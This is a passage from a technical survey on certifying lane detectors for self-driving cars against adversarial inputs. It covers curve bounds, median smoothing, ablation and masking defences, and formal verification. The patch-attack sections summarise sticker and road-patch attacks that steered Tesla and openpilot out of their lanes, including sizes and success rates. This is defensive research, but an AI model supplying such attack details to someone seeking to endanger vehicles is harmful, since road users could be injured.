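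The bound may still be looser than necessary. An inner control point never has a weight above 4/9, so moving one by 10 pixels moves the curve by at most 4.4 pixels. If the curve is nearly straight, the inner points can slide along it and hardly change its shape. Feng and colleagues found in training that the distance between two sets of control points was a poor measure of the distance between the curves. Comparing 100 points along each curve instead raised the F1 score of a basic version of their detector on CULane from 63.74 to 68.89. For the same reason, it makes sense to certify points on the curve even when the control points are available.

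Every parameter of a polynomial or Bézier curve affects the whole line, so an error far ahead can shift the line near the car. Wang and colleagues note that different parts of a Bézier curve may compete with each other, which reduces accuracy. Pittner uses B-splines in LaneCPP because each control point affects only a nearby stretch of the line.

### Curvature on the road and in the image

Curvature is the inverse of a bend's radius, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. For a line $x(z)$ on the road it is

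$$\kappa = \frac{x''}{\left(1 + x'^2\right)^{3/2}}, \qquad x' = c_1 + 2c_2 z + 3c_3 z^2, \qquad x'' = 2c_2 + 6c_3 z.$$

As long as the line runs nearly in the car's direction, $x''$ alone is a good approximation of the curvature. At a slope of 0.1, the two differ by only 1.5%.

This has to be the curvature of the line on the road, because perspective distorts its curvature in the image. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Lane Shape Prediction with Transformers*, worked out how a cubic on flat ground looks to a level camera. If $u$ is the horizontal position in the image and $v$ the number of rows below the horizon, the cubic becomes

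$$u = \frac{k'}{v^2} + \frac{m'}{v} + n' + b'v.$$

The four terms come from the cubic, quadratic, linear and constant terms of the lane's curve on the road, in that order. A straight road has only the last two and stays straight in the image. A gentle, steady bend adds $m'/v$, whose second derivative is $2m'/v^3$. For example, if a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres ahead is 150 rows below the horizon and a point 50 metres ahead is 30 rows below. The bend's second derivative in the image is therefore 125 times as large at 50 metres as at 10.

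PolyLaneNet's cubic in image rows can only approximate this shape. LSTR, the detector of Liu, Yuan and colleagues, predicts the terms of the formula directly, with an adjustment for the camera's tilt. A program can then calculate the road's curvature and the tilt from these terms and the camera's own properties. LSTR also assumes that all lines in an image bend alike, so it uses the same curvature terms for each. A single certificate for those terms would cover the curvature of every line, but an attack that disturbs one line might change the predicted curvature of all of them.

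Separate intervals for LSTR's parameters can give even worse bounds than separate intervals for a cubic's coefficients. One parameter is essentially the height of the horizon, and the formula divides by the squared distance to it. Ten rows below the horizon, an error of 3 rows in that height can double the first term. The coefficients are also unbounded, and the supplement to *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* reports that the resulting numerical problems made about 30% of LSTR's training runs on CULane fail. Smoothing the position or curvature directly avoids the intervals but not the network's instability.

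### How little a position band limits curvature

Narrow position bands still leave a lot of room for false bends. Suppose a certificate keeps the line within ±0.1 metres at three points 10 metres apart. An attacker might shift the outer two points to the right and the middle one to the left. For a parabola through the three points, this changes the second derivative by

$$\frac{0.1 + 2 \times 0.1 + 0.1}{10^2} = 0.004 \text{ per metre},$$

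which is the curvature of a bend with a radius of 250 metres. A straight road could therefore look like such a bend. A real 500-metre bend could look like a 500-metre bend in the opposite direction, or like one of 167 metres in the right direction.

Adding more points doesn't help. With points 5 metres apart, the same band allows an error of 0.016 per metre, four times as much. These figures also hold only for a parabola. Other curves can ripple inside the band, even if it covers every distance. A ripple that swings 0.1 metres to each side every 10 metres reaches a second derivative of about 0.04 per metre, which is a radius of curvature of only 25 metres.

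A finite limit requires a further assumption about the line, such as that it belongs to a fixed family of curves. If the reported line is always the cubic through four certified medians, 10 metres apart and each bounded to ±0.1 metres, its second derivative can change by at most 0.004 per metre at the two inner points and 0.012 per metre at the two ends.

A limit on how quickly the curvature changes also works. Let $e(z)$ be the difference between the tampered line and the clean one. If its third derivative never exceeds $M$, and $|e|$ is at most $b$ at three points a distance $h$ apart, then at the middle point

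$$|e''| \le \frac{4b}{h^2} + \frac{hM}{3}.$$

For example, a road that changes steadily from straight to a 500-metre bend over 100 metres has a third derivative of about 0.00002. If both lines stay within that limit, $M$ is 0.00004. With $b = 0.1$ metres, the bound is 0.0041 per metre for points 10 metres apart and 0.0013 for points 20 metres apart. The assumption is useful mainly because it makes the wider spacing safe.

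But road-design rules can't justify the assumption, because they limit how sharply a real road bends, while the proof needs a limit on what the detector may report under attack. Pittner's LaneCPP includes curvature limits as penalties in training. This raised the F1 score on a benchmark of 3D lane lines from 65.0 to 66.7, but nothing enforces the limits after training. For a proof, the program would have to enforce them on the final line and then recompute the position bounds, since enforcing the limits can move the line.

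Directly smoothing the curvature needs no such assumption. The program computes $\kappa$ at, for example, 20 metres for each noisy copy and bounds the median as it would for any other number. Even separate coefficient intervals may bound curvature more tightly than position bands do. The illustrative intervals in the first table allow a position error of half a metre at 30 metres, but they limit the error in the second derivative there to 0.0013 per metre.

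### Does a short output make a detector stable?

A detector that returns only a few coefficients might be harder to disturb, because a cubic can't zigzag. There is some evidence for this. In Sato and Chen's patch attacks, the simulated car drifted least with PolyLaneNet. Feng and colleagues found that in dazzling light, the larger version of BézierLaneNet had an F1 score of 69.20, compared with 61.57 for the larger version of the mask detector SCNN. They credit the whole-curve output, which depends less on local texture. But the smaller versions scored 62.49 and 62.20, so the output format can't be the whole explanation.

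A short output restricts the shapes a line can take but not how far the line can move. The choice of parameters also matters a lot. When Feng and colleagues made their network predict a cubic polynomial instead of a Bézier curve, its F1 score on CULane fell from 75.41 to 5.01. According to their supplement, the average error was about 33 pixels even on the training images, despite many attempts to tune the training. Liu and colleagues, in their work on cheap hardware, also list unstable high-order coefficients among the main weaknesses of curve detectors.

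A polynomial detector may be stable for a bad reason, such as a bias towards straight lines. Tabelini and colleagues found that PolyLaneNet's lines were very accurate close to the car, less accurate near the horizon, and poor where the road curved strongly. They suspect that this bias, which Sato and Chen later cited, is the cause. Liu, Yuan and colleagues instead blame the detector's design, which they say neglects the wider context of the image and the structure of the road.

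The bias is a conjecture, but the measurements fit it. Tabelini and colleagues trained versions of PolyLaneNet that output straight lines, parabolas and cubics. They write that using straight lines lowered accuracy on TuSimple by 0.35 percentage points, but their table shows no loss, with 88.63% for straight lines and 88.62% for cubics. A finer measure of the error in the car's own lane improved only from 2.532 for straight lines to 2.314 for cubics. When they fitted curves directly to the labelled test lines, the same measure improved from 1.512 to 0.732. The trained network seems to benefit little from being able to output curves, although other errors could be hiding some of the gain.

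CULane has a separate score for curves. Feng and colleagues compared these detectors, each with a ResNet-18 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features).

| Detector | Output | F1, all scenes | F1, curves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Mask | 72.19 | 65.58 | 6.6 |
| UFLD | Row positions | 68.4 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| LaneATT | Line anchors | 74.88 | 63.18 | 11.7 |
| LSTR | Polynomial | 68.72 | 56.64 | 12.1 |
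| BézierLaneNet | Bézier curve | 73.67 | 58.98 | 14.7 |

The two curve detectors lose the most, but LaneATT loses almost as much, so the problem isn't unique to curve detectors. With the larger ResNet-34, BézierLaneNet still loses 13.1 points on curves, while UFLD loses only 2.8. Feng and colleagues say that curvature is hard to learn from CULane because almost all of its lines are straight.

Suppose a detector with this bias reports a straight line where the road has a 500-metre bend. At 30 metres, the reported line is 0.9 metres off. If noise hardly affects the output, the certified band might be ±0.1 metres, and the true line would lie far outside it. Measuring the clean error separately on bends would reveal the problem. An average score on TuSimple might not, since a detector that drew only straight lines could still reach 96.22% accuracy.

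## Bounding lane position when a patch lies on the road

The bounds so far cover small changes spread over the whole image. Under the patch threat model, an attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, so a certificate has to rely on the patch's limited area. Whether that works for lanes depends on how much of the markings the patch covers.

### What researchers have put on the road

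*Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, describes the best-known test on a production car. Tencent's Keen Security Lab, working with Hong Kong Polytechnic University, used white stickers 1 centimetre wide to test a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. One strip 1.5 metres long was enough to make the car's lane detector report a line where there was none. In a separate test at a crossroads, where the real markings stop, stickers led the self-steering car 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at about 40 kilometres an hour.

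Jing and colleagues give the time for this swerve as 0.918 seconds, too short for a driver to react. That is probably an underestimate, because it matches a car already driving at 30 degrees to the road. To swerve that quickly from a straight course, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The Tesla's detector also returned a map of pixels, so the test is only weak evidence about detectors that return curves or row positions.

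Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied the harder case of a road with intact markings. Their Dirty Road Patch looks like a repaired and dirty stretch of asphalt. It uses only shades of grey darker than the lane lines and leaves the lines unchanged. The standard version is 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide, wider than a 3.6-metre highway lane.

The patch was digitally inserted into 80 recorded driving scenes and tested on openpilot, which still steered by lane lines at the time. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the study took as a driver's average reaction time. A car starting at the lane centre leaves its lane after drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. The success rate was 100% with a 36-metre patch and 66%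 with a 12-metre patch.

The patch has to fool the detector over many frames because openpilot limits how fast the steering wheel turns. At 72 kilometres an hour, fooling a single frame moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres.

The physical evidence is less direct, because Sato and colleagues never drove a car over a full-size patch. They printed a road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and pointed openpilot's camera at them. The software computed a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed the patch to cause. In another test, with a Toyota Camry, they fed the false lane lines directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, and its emergency braking never came on.

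Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same kind of patch on four types of detector. They attacked each of 20 recorded highway drives both to the left and to the right, and let openpilot's controller steer by the detected lines. They also tested a simpler attack that draws one line on the road. The last three columns give the share of runs in which the simulated car drifted more than 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds. For the attacks, only drift in the intended direction counts.

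| Detector | TuSimple accuracy under the patch | No attack | Patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchors) | 51% | 20% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN (mask) | 58% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| UFLD (row positions) | 36% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (polynomial) | 53% | 5% | 48% | 30% |

Part of PolyLaneNet's apparent robustness, the highest of the detectors, came from the difficulty of searching for an attack on it, which a certificate can't rely on. Its bias towards straight lines must also help on highways. Attacks optimised against LaneATT worked better on PolyLaneNet than attacks optimised against PolyLaneNet itself. If drifting to either side counts as success, the line optimised against LaneATT succeeded in 90% of PolyLaneNet's runs, and the line optimised against PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48%. For patches, the rates were 88% and 78%.

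Other networks with continuous outputs have the same weakness. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks networks that estimate the distance or movement of every pixel, using only the networks' outputs. With 50,000 queries, its patch caused a relative distance error of 43.5% in a Google online service for portraits.

### Why an ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover the patch

Take an illustrative patch that covers 200 by 60 pixels in the image. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is roughly a sheet 2 metres wide and 6 or 7 metres long, starting 10 metres ahead. If it changes each colour value by 0.2 in the root-mean-square sense, its ℓ2 size is

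$$\sqrt{200 \times 60 \times 3 \times 0.2^2} \approx 38,$$

about a hundred times the radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified for object detectors. The standard Dirty Road Patch is much bigger. With its near edge 7 metres ahead, it covers about 80,000 pixels, and the same average change gives an ℓ2 size of about 98.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because each noisy copy would then contain nothing a lane detector could use. With 2,000 copies, median smoothing gives a finite bound only for radii up to about 2.5 times the noise's standard deviation. A radius of 38 therefore requires a standard deviation of about 15, which is fifteen times the difference between black and white.

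A better proof wouldn't help either, because the threat model allows too large a change at this radius. Suppose a lane line covers 10 by 300 pixels and is brighter than the road by 0.3. Erasing it changes the image by 28 in ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 certificate for radius 38 would therefore have to cover an image without the line, even if the real patch lies between the lines without touching them.

Small stickers are a partial exception. One of the most effective marks that Jing and colleagues found in their digital search was 1 centimetre wide and 92 centimetres long, and raised the brightness by only 12 steps out of 255. Seen through the illustrative camera from nearly 14 metres away, such a mark has an ℓ2 size of about 0.2, within the range of existing certificates. A real white strip that is 1.5 metres long and 0.4 brighter than the road stands out more, with a size of about 2 from 12 metres away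 and 7 from 5 metres away. An ℓ2 certificate might therefore cover a faint mark in the distance, but it would stop holding as the car approached.

Sato and colleagues tested five simple filters as defences, including Gaussian noise and image compression. At every setting that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. This suggests that the noise a lane detector can tolerate is far too weak to hide such a patch, although the experiment didn't test median smoothing, which combines results from many noisy copies of the image.

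### What a certificate tells a car that is already under attack

A car with an ℓ2 certificate could drive over such a patch without any warning. Suppose the patch shifts the detected line by 80 pixels, and the detector then finds this false line in nearly every noisy copy. Median smoothing would put a narrow band around the false line. The band would be valid, since no further change of size 0.36 could move the line out of it, but the patch would already have moved the line.

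In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise this as a general objection to certified defences. Many tampered inputs have certificates, as clean ones do, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. They warn that the word "guarantee" can lead people to drop other protections. They also point out that certificates can help an attacker by showing where no attack can succeed, which narrows the search.

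The best reply is that the car doesn't have to detect whether it is under attack. As long as the attack stays within the threat model, the band computed from the received image also contains the position that the detector would have reported without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept the equivalent point for classifiers. An attacker known to stay within the certified limit can't change the predicted class, though that class may have been wrong even without an attack.

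Their objection is therefore strongest where the threat model doesn't fit, as with ℓ2 certificates and road patches. They also argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal a user can act on at present. A band for a lane position gives more information because its width is a number, so the car could slow down or hand control back to the driver when the band becomes too wide. This would work against a patch only if the band's guarantee covers patches.

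### Counting the views that a patch can touch

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a certificate against patches for image classifiers. They show the network one narrow vertical band of the image and blank out the rest, instead of adding noise. They repeat this with the band at every horizontal position and count the network's predicted class each time as one vote. A band that would run off the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image 800 pixels wide gives 800 ablated views.

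The patch can only influence views whose band overlaps it. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide and the band $s$ pixels wide, there are at most

$$\Delta = m + s - 1$$

such views. Each of them could switch its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes. This holds for any content of the patch and any position. It also holds with certainty, because the method runs through all the views instead of sampling them.

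On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against a 5-by-5-pixel patch, and accuracy without an attack was 83.8%. On ImageNet, they certified only 13.9% of images against a 42-by-42-pixel patch, and accuracy without an attack was 44.6%.

Lane positions are numbers, so counting votes isn't enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median instead, though for a different problem in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Their simplest defence is to train many models on separate parts of the data and return the median prediction. Each tampered training example can then affect only one model.

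Their central lemma concerns nothing but a list of numbers. Take an odd number $T$ of values, of which $L$ are at or below some limit. The median stays at or below that limit as long as the attacker replaces no more than

$$R = L - \left\lceil \tfrac{T}{2} \right\rceil$$

of them. It makes no difference whether a value is wrong because of poisoned training data or a patch on the road, so the lemma applies to ablated views too.

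One tampered training example corrupts only one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's models, but even a patch one pixel wide touches 100 ablated views if the bands are 100 pixels wide. Their models also predict from the whole input, whereas an ablated view contains only a strip of it.

For a lane detector, the program would record the line's position in a given row for each view, sort the positions, and report the middle one. If the reported value is number $k$ in the sorted list $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_n$, then under any permitted patch

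$$v_{k-\Delta} \;\le\; \text{median} \;\le\; v_{k+\Delta}.$$

The upper limit holds because $k+\Delta$ values lie at or below it, and the patch can raise at most $\Delta$ of them. At least $k$ values therefore stay at or below it, so the $k$-th smallest value can't exceed it. The lower limit follows in the same way.

With 800 views and bands 100 pixels wide, a patch 120 pixels wide touches at most $\Delta = 120 + 100 - 1 = 219$ views. An even number of views has two middle values, and the program can use the lower one, the 400th. The certified interval then runs from the 181st to the 619th value, or from about the 23rd to the 77th percentile. For patches wider than 300 pixels, $\Delta$ is at least 400 and the lower limit would fall below the first value, so the bound fails.

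These percentiles span a narrower range than those for Gaussian noise, where the band ran from about the 7.5th to the 92.5th before allowing for sampling error. Here about a fifth of the views can be far off on each side without widening the band.

The program can move the band 20 pixels at a time, which reduces the 800 views to 40, of which the patch touches at most 11. The bound then runs from the 9th to the 31st value, almost the same percentiles as with all 800 views. At 300 images per second, this takes 0.13 seconds instead of 2.7.

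The program can also narrow the band without more network runs. The simple count is based on an attacker who can pick any 219 views, but a patch always touches neighbouring ones. For each possible patch position, the program can set aside the views the patch would touch and work out how far they could shift the median. The widest result over all positions is still a valid bound.

Levine and Feizi certify class labels against patches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd certify numerical predictions against poisoned training data. Nobody appears to have combined the two methods for lanes, or to have published any other patch certificate for a lane detector that returns positions or curves. It is less certain that no patch certificate exists for other kinds of regression.

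### Why lanes are a hard case

The method works best when many separate parts of the image are each enough to determine the answer. A strip of a dog photograph often shows enough fur to recognise a dog, but a strip of a road scene may show none of the lane line.

If the left lane line lies 1.8 metres to the left of the illustrative camera, then in an image 800 pixels wide it runs from the centre of the horizon down to the left edge and never enters the right half. Bands 100 pixels wide overlap the line in only 499 of the 800 views, and some of those show just a sliver. If the other 301 views return infinity for "no line", every sorted value beyond the 499th is infinite. Even a patch one pixel wide gives $\Delta = 100$ and puts the upper limit at the 500th value, which is infinite, so the certificate fails against patches of any size.

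A network trained to guess when a view shows no line would learn to return the usual position of a lane line. Most views would then give that position whatever the road looked like, so the band would be narrow, but the car would be steering by an average of the training data.

A better option is to leave out the views that find no line. The patch can add, remove or change votes, but it still moves the median by at most $\Delta$ places. With 499 votes and a patch 120 pixels wide, the band runs from the 31st to the 469th value, or about the 6th to the 94th percentile. The bound now fails for patches wider than 150 pixels.

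The detector's predictions from the remaining views must still agree, but on bends they won't. A bend with a radius of 500 metres shifts the line sideways by 2.5 metres at a distance of 50 metres, which is 50 pixels in the image. Over the first 6 metres, the shift is less than 4 centimetres. A detector given a view of only that part can't determine where the line will be at 50 metres, so it will probably continue the line straight ahead.

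Horizontal bands suit lanes better, because nearly every strip of road contains a piece of both lines. Suppose the road fills 250 rows of the image and each band is 30 rows high. That gives 221 views without wrapping around, and a patch 60 rows high touches 89 of them. The bound for this patch runs from the 22nd to the 200th value, or from about the 10th to the 90th percentile. The method gives a bound for patches up to 81 rows high. The detector still has to extend the line from the short piece in each view to all the other rows.

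The patch grows in the image as the car approaches, which is a problem for either kind of band. The table gives the pixel widths of two patches in the illustrative camera's image.

| Distance to the patch | Patch 1.2 m wide | Patch 5.4 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 60 | 270 |
| 10 m | 120 | 540 |
| 6 m | 200 | 900 |

The smaller patch stays under the 150-pixel limit until the car is 8 metres away. Horizontal bands also cover less road as the car approaches. Their limit of 81 rows allows a patch almost 12 metres long if it starts 10 metres ahead, but less than 3 metres long if it starts 6 metres ahead. The car would therefore lose its certificate as it reaches the part of the road that matters most for steering.

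No method can bound the effect of the full Dirty Road Patch under the patch threat model alone. The patch covers both lines of the lane for 36 metres, and the threat model lets an attacker repaint them anywhere within that area. The resulting image could look exactly like an unaltered picture of a different road. The real attack leaves the markings visible, so a narrower threat model could forbid changes to them. But applying that rule requires knowing which pixels belong to the markings, which is what the detector is meant to find.

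### Covering the patch with a mask

PatchCleanser, a certified defence for image classifiers from 2022, takes the opposite approach. It hides a small part of the image with a mask and runs the network on the rest. It repeats this with a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch lies, at least one covers it completely. With that mask in place, the network's output is the same as it would be without the attack, but the defender doesn't know which mask that is.

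Each masked view still shows most of the road, which helps with detecting lanes. But the patch may remain visible in every view except the one that masks it, so the median gives no protection. If 29 of 30 masks leave the patch visible, 29 of the 30 lane positions may be wrong.

The range from the smallest to the largest position is still useful because it always contains the position the detector would output with the patch hidden. If all the masked views place the line within 10 pixels of each other, any of them is within 10 pixels of that position. This partly addresses the complaint of Cullen and colleagues, because an attacker can't make all the views agree closely on a position far from the one with the patch hidden. But the attacker can make the range as wide as they like, which might force the car to hand control back to the driver every time it encounters a patch.

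PatchCleanser gets around this for classes by applying a second mask on top of the first. A similar procedure works for numbers:

1. For each mask, run the detector with that mask alone and then with every other mask added to it.
2. Measure the spread of these answers, which is the difference between the largest and the smallest.
3. Choose the mask with the smallest spread and return its answer without a second mask.

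Suppose that on the clean image all these answers, for every mask and pair of masks, lie within a range of $\tau$ pixels. Now add a patch, and let $c$ be the mask that covers it. The patch doesn't affect any answer in $c$'s group, so their spread is at most $\tau$, and the spread of the chosen group can't be larger. The chosen group also contains an answer for which $c$ was the second mask, and the patch doesn't affect that answer either. The returned position is therefore within $\tau$ of an unaffected answer, and the attack can move it by at most $2\tau$.

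If $\tau$ is 6 pixels, for example, the line can't move by more than 12, so the detector stays within TuSimple's 20-pixel tolerance wherever its error on the clean image is at most 8. If the program uses the largest spread over all rows, it can return a complete line from a single view, which avoids the jumps that separate medians can cause.

On the road, the car can't compute $\tau$ because it doesn't have the clean image. It can compute the spread of the chosen group from the image it received, and use that to bound how far its answer may be from the answer on a view that hides the patch and perhaps one other area. The bound doesn't show whether hiding part of a line makes the detector fail even without an attack.

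The number of runs depends on how many masks are needed. In an image of 800 by 320 pixels, 30 masks of 300 by 90 pixels are enough to cover a 200 by 60 patch anywhere in the lower 200 rows. These masks form 435 pairs, so there are 465 runs, one for each mask and one for each pair, which take about 1.5 seconds at 300 images per second. For the standard Dirty Road Patch seen from 7 metres away, each mask would have to be at least 770 pixels wide and 180 high, which would hide most of the road.

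CertMask, a later defence for classifiers, saves time by using a single round of masks, with several masks covering each possible patch position. When the output is a number, the answers from views that hide the patch must outnumber the rest. Otherwise, the patch could make an equally large group of answers agree on a different lane position. To guarantee that most views hide the patch, the average mask would have to cover more than half of the possible patch positions, and the views would again show only part of the road.

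### Checking patches by optimisation

Formal verification calculates how far the output of an unmodified network can move. An earlier patch certificate by Chiang and colleagues propagated intervals through the network separately for each patch position. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the patch's position as one of the unknowns in a single optimisation problem.

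The method divides the image into fixed groups of 4 pixels and lets the attacker change any one group, or ten in some tests. The exact problem has a yes-or-no variable for each group and takes a long time to solve. The relaxed version replaces these variables with one limit on the sum of the changes over all groups, each measured by its ℓ2 norm. It allows every attack in the exact problem and some others, so any bound it proves is still valid. On average, the relaxation raised the computed worst case by only 0.34%.

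All the tests used tiny networks. The timing test used images of handwritten digits reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. The exact version took 116 seconds and the relaxed version 0.08 seconds on its largest network, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Further tests used the full 28 by 28 pixel images, with networks of two layers of 20 neurons and three layers of 100.

For the smaller model, trained on attacked images, the method verified 91% of 100 test digits, compared with 70% for the best older method. For the larger model, trained normally, it verified 69%, while two older methods verified 84%. The older methods were designed for changes spread over the whole image, so they seem to have been solving a harder problem. "Verified" means only that the attacker can't turn the digit into one particular wrong digit.

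The threat model covers less than a real patch could do. The ℓ2 size of the change within each group was at most 0.30, and in some tests only 0.02, so the attacker couldn't turn a black group white. A real patch also wouldn't line up with a fixed grid. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that groups can reflect where a patch could realistically go, which excludes the sky.

The mathematics would suit a polynomial lane detector. The method finds the largest value of a weighted sum of the network's outputs, which for a classifier is the difference between two scores. The lane position that PolyLaneNet predicts at a given row is also a weighted sum of outputs, in this case four polynomial coefficients. Running the method once for the largest position and once for the smallest would give a certified band for the lane position at that row.

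The obstacle is the size of the square matrix the method uses, which has a row for every input value and every neuron. In the timing test, the matrix had at most 76 rows. A colour image of 800 by 320 pixels has 768,000 values, so its matrix would have about 590 billion entries even without the neurons, and would take up 4.7 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Shrinking the camera image to 28 pixels across would make the matrix fit in memory, but each pixel would then span 46 pixels of the original TuSimple image, more than twice the 20-pixel tolerance.

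## Guarantees for keypoint networks and openpilot lane lines without smoothing

Median smoothing and ablated views both replace the detector with a new predictor that has to run many times per image. Formal verification and run-time checks keep the detector's own output. Formal verification, which Nakagawa and colleagues applied to patches, computes a bound from the network's weights. A run-time check tests whether the detector's output fits the image.

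### How a verifier bounds a network

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If every pixel lies in a known interval, interval bound propagation uses ordinary arithmetic to compute an interval for every sum, then for every ReLU, and eventually for the network's output. The method is fast and the output is certain to lie in the final interval, but that interval is often far too wide.

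Suppose a toy detector sees a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 and returns the lane position

$$400 + 10a + 10b, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(2x-1), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(1-2x).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives a band from 400 to 420 pixels. But whenever one is positive, the other is zero, so the position never exceeds 410.

Tighter methods keep a formula in $x$ for each neuron instead of two numbers. For any sum $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, which gives $a \le x$ and $b \le 1-x$. Adding these cancels $x$ and lowers the upper bound to 410. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) explains that such formulas capture how neurons depend on one another, which plain intervals can't do.

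In a real network, the formulas still leave some slack at every neuron whose sum could be positive or negative. A verifier can remove that slack by treating the two cases separately, since the neuron follows a straight line within each. But 30 such neurons can produce over a billion combinations. Some verifiers therefore use branch-and-bound, which splits one neuron at a time and drops every branch that the bounds already settle. Others give each undecided neuron a yes-or-no variable and use a mixed-integer solver, which handles optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers.

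*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers. Complete verifiers give a definite answer unless they run out of time, but they suit only small networks. Incomplete verifiers handle larger networks but may end without an answer.

### A steering network at Audi

An early study, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), avoided the size problem by verifying only the last layers of a driving network that Audi had developed as a backup system. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation directly from the camera image, without first outputting lane lines.

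Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixel values, so they trained a second, small network to recognise right-hand bends from the neuron values in one of the main network's late layers. A mixed-integer solver then searched for values in that layer that the small network would classify as a right-hand bend and from which the main network would steer far to the left. If no such values exist, no image can produce them, whatever the earlier layers compute.

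Cheng and colleagues recorded the values that the late layer produced on the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, and searched only within those ranges. Allowing every possible value would make the proof fail on combinations that no real road produces. Separate minimum and maximum values for each neuron were often still too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only while the values stay within the recorded ranges, so a monitor in the car has to check that they do.

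Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on such a bend, and suspected that a weakness in the network itself was the cause. The unproved statement is more useful for lane keeping, because a car that goes straight on a bend also leaves its lane.

This kind of proof covers a whole class of images, whereas a robustness certificate covers changes to one image. But it relies on the small network recognising every right-hand bend. If the network misses a share $\gamma$ of the cases, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. A road patch could exploit this by making a right-hand bend produce the neuron values of a left-hand one. The small network would then report a left-hand bend, and the proved statement would no longer apply. All values may also stay within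 their recorded ranges, in which case the monitor would not raise an alarm.

### Giving each keypoint its own limit

Later work verified complete networks, though on smaller images. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that locates a parked aircraft. A network finds 23 fixed points on the aircraft, called keypoints, in a photograph, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. For each keypoint, the network returns a heatmap, a grid of scores whose peak marks the keypoint's location.

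The threat model consists of blends. The user supplies the original image $X_0$ and several altered versions $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the certificate covers every weighted average

$$X = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i X_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i = 1.$$

Two altered versions, one slightly darker and one slightly brighter, cover every brightness level in between. In other tests, each altered version has a person, vehicle or other object pasted into the scene, and the blends contain fainter copies of these objects. The certificate doesn't cover the same object elsewhere in the scene, so it is much weaker than a certificate for the patch threat model.

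Luo and colleagues set a tolerance for the aircraft's pose of 10 degrees about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. They used a linear approximation to find which combinations of keypoint errors keep the pose within that tolerance. The verification tools of the time couldn't handle a limit on combinations, so Luo's team gave each keypoint its own rectangle, chosen so that the pose stays acceptable even if all 23 points move to the worst corners at once. They then pooled each heatmap into cells the size of the keypoint's rectangle. The verifier only had to prove that the cell containing the true point always keeps the highest average score, which is a classification problem.

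Two steps in this argument rely on measurements instead of proof. The pooling argument assumes that each heatmap is symmetric with a single peak, which was approximately true in the images examined. The linear approximation can also allow a pose outside the tolerance, but this happened in only about one in 1,000 random tests at the original tolerance.

The separate rectangles exclude nearly all acceptable keypoint errors. When Luo and colleagues drew random poses within the tolerance and computed the resulting keypoint errors, only about 3 in 100,000 had all the points inside their rectangles. With a network of about 657,000 parameters and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they verified 55% of the images when the altered versions had two to four objects away from the aircraft. When the objects overlapped the aircraft, they verified 42% with two altered versions and 28% with four. Widening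 the pose tolerance by half raised the last two figures to 74% and 50%.

### One limit for all the keypoints

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, kept the limit on combinations and verified it directly. Write $\delta v$ for the list of all horizontal and vertical keypoint errors. The acceptable combinations are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities,

$$P\,\delta v \le b.$$

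The method first uses bound propagation to compute a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from the permitted images. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search this set for heatmaps whose peaks break at least one inequality. If there are none, the network is certified for that image. If the solver finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network may never produce.

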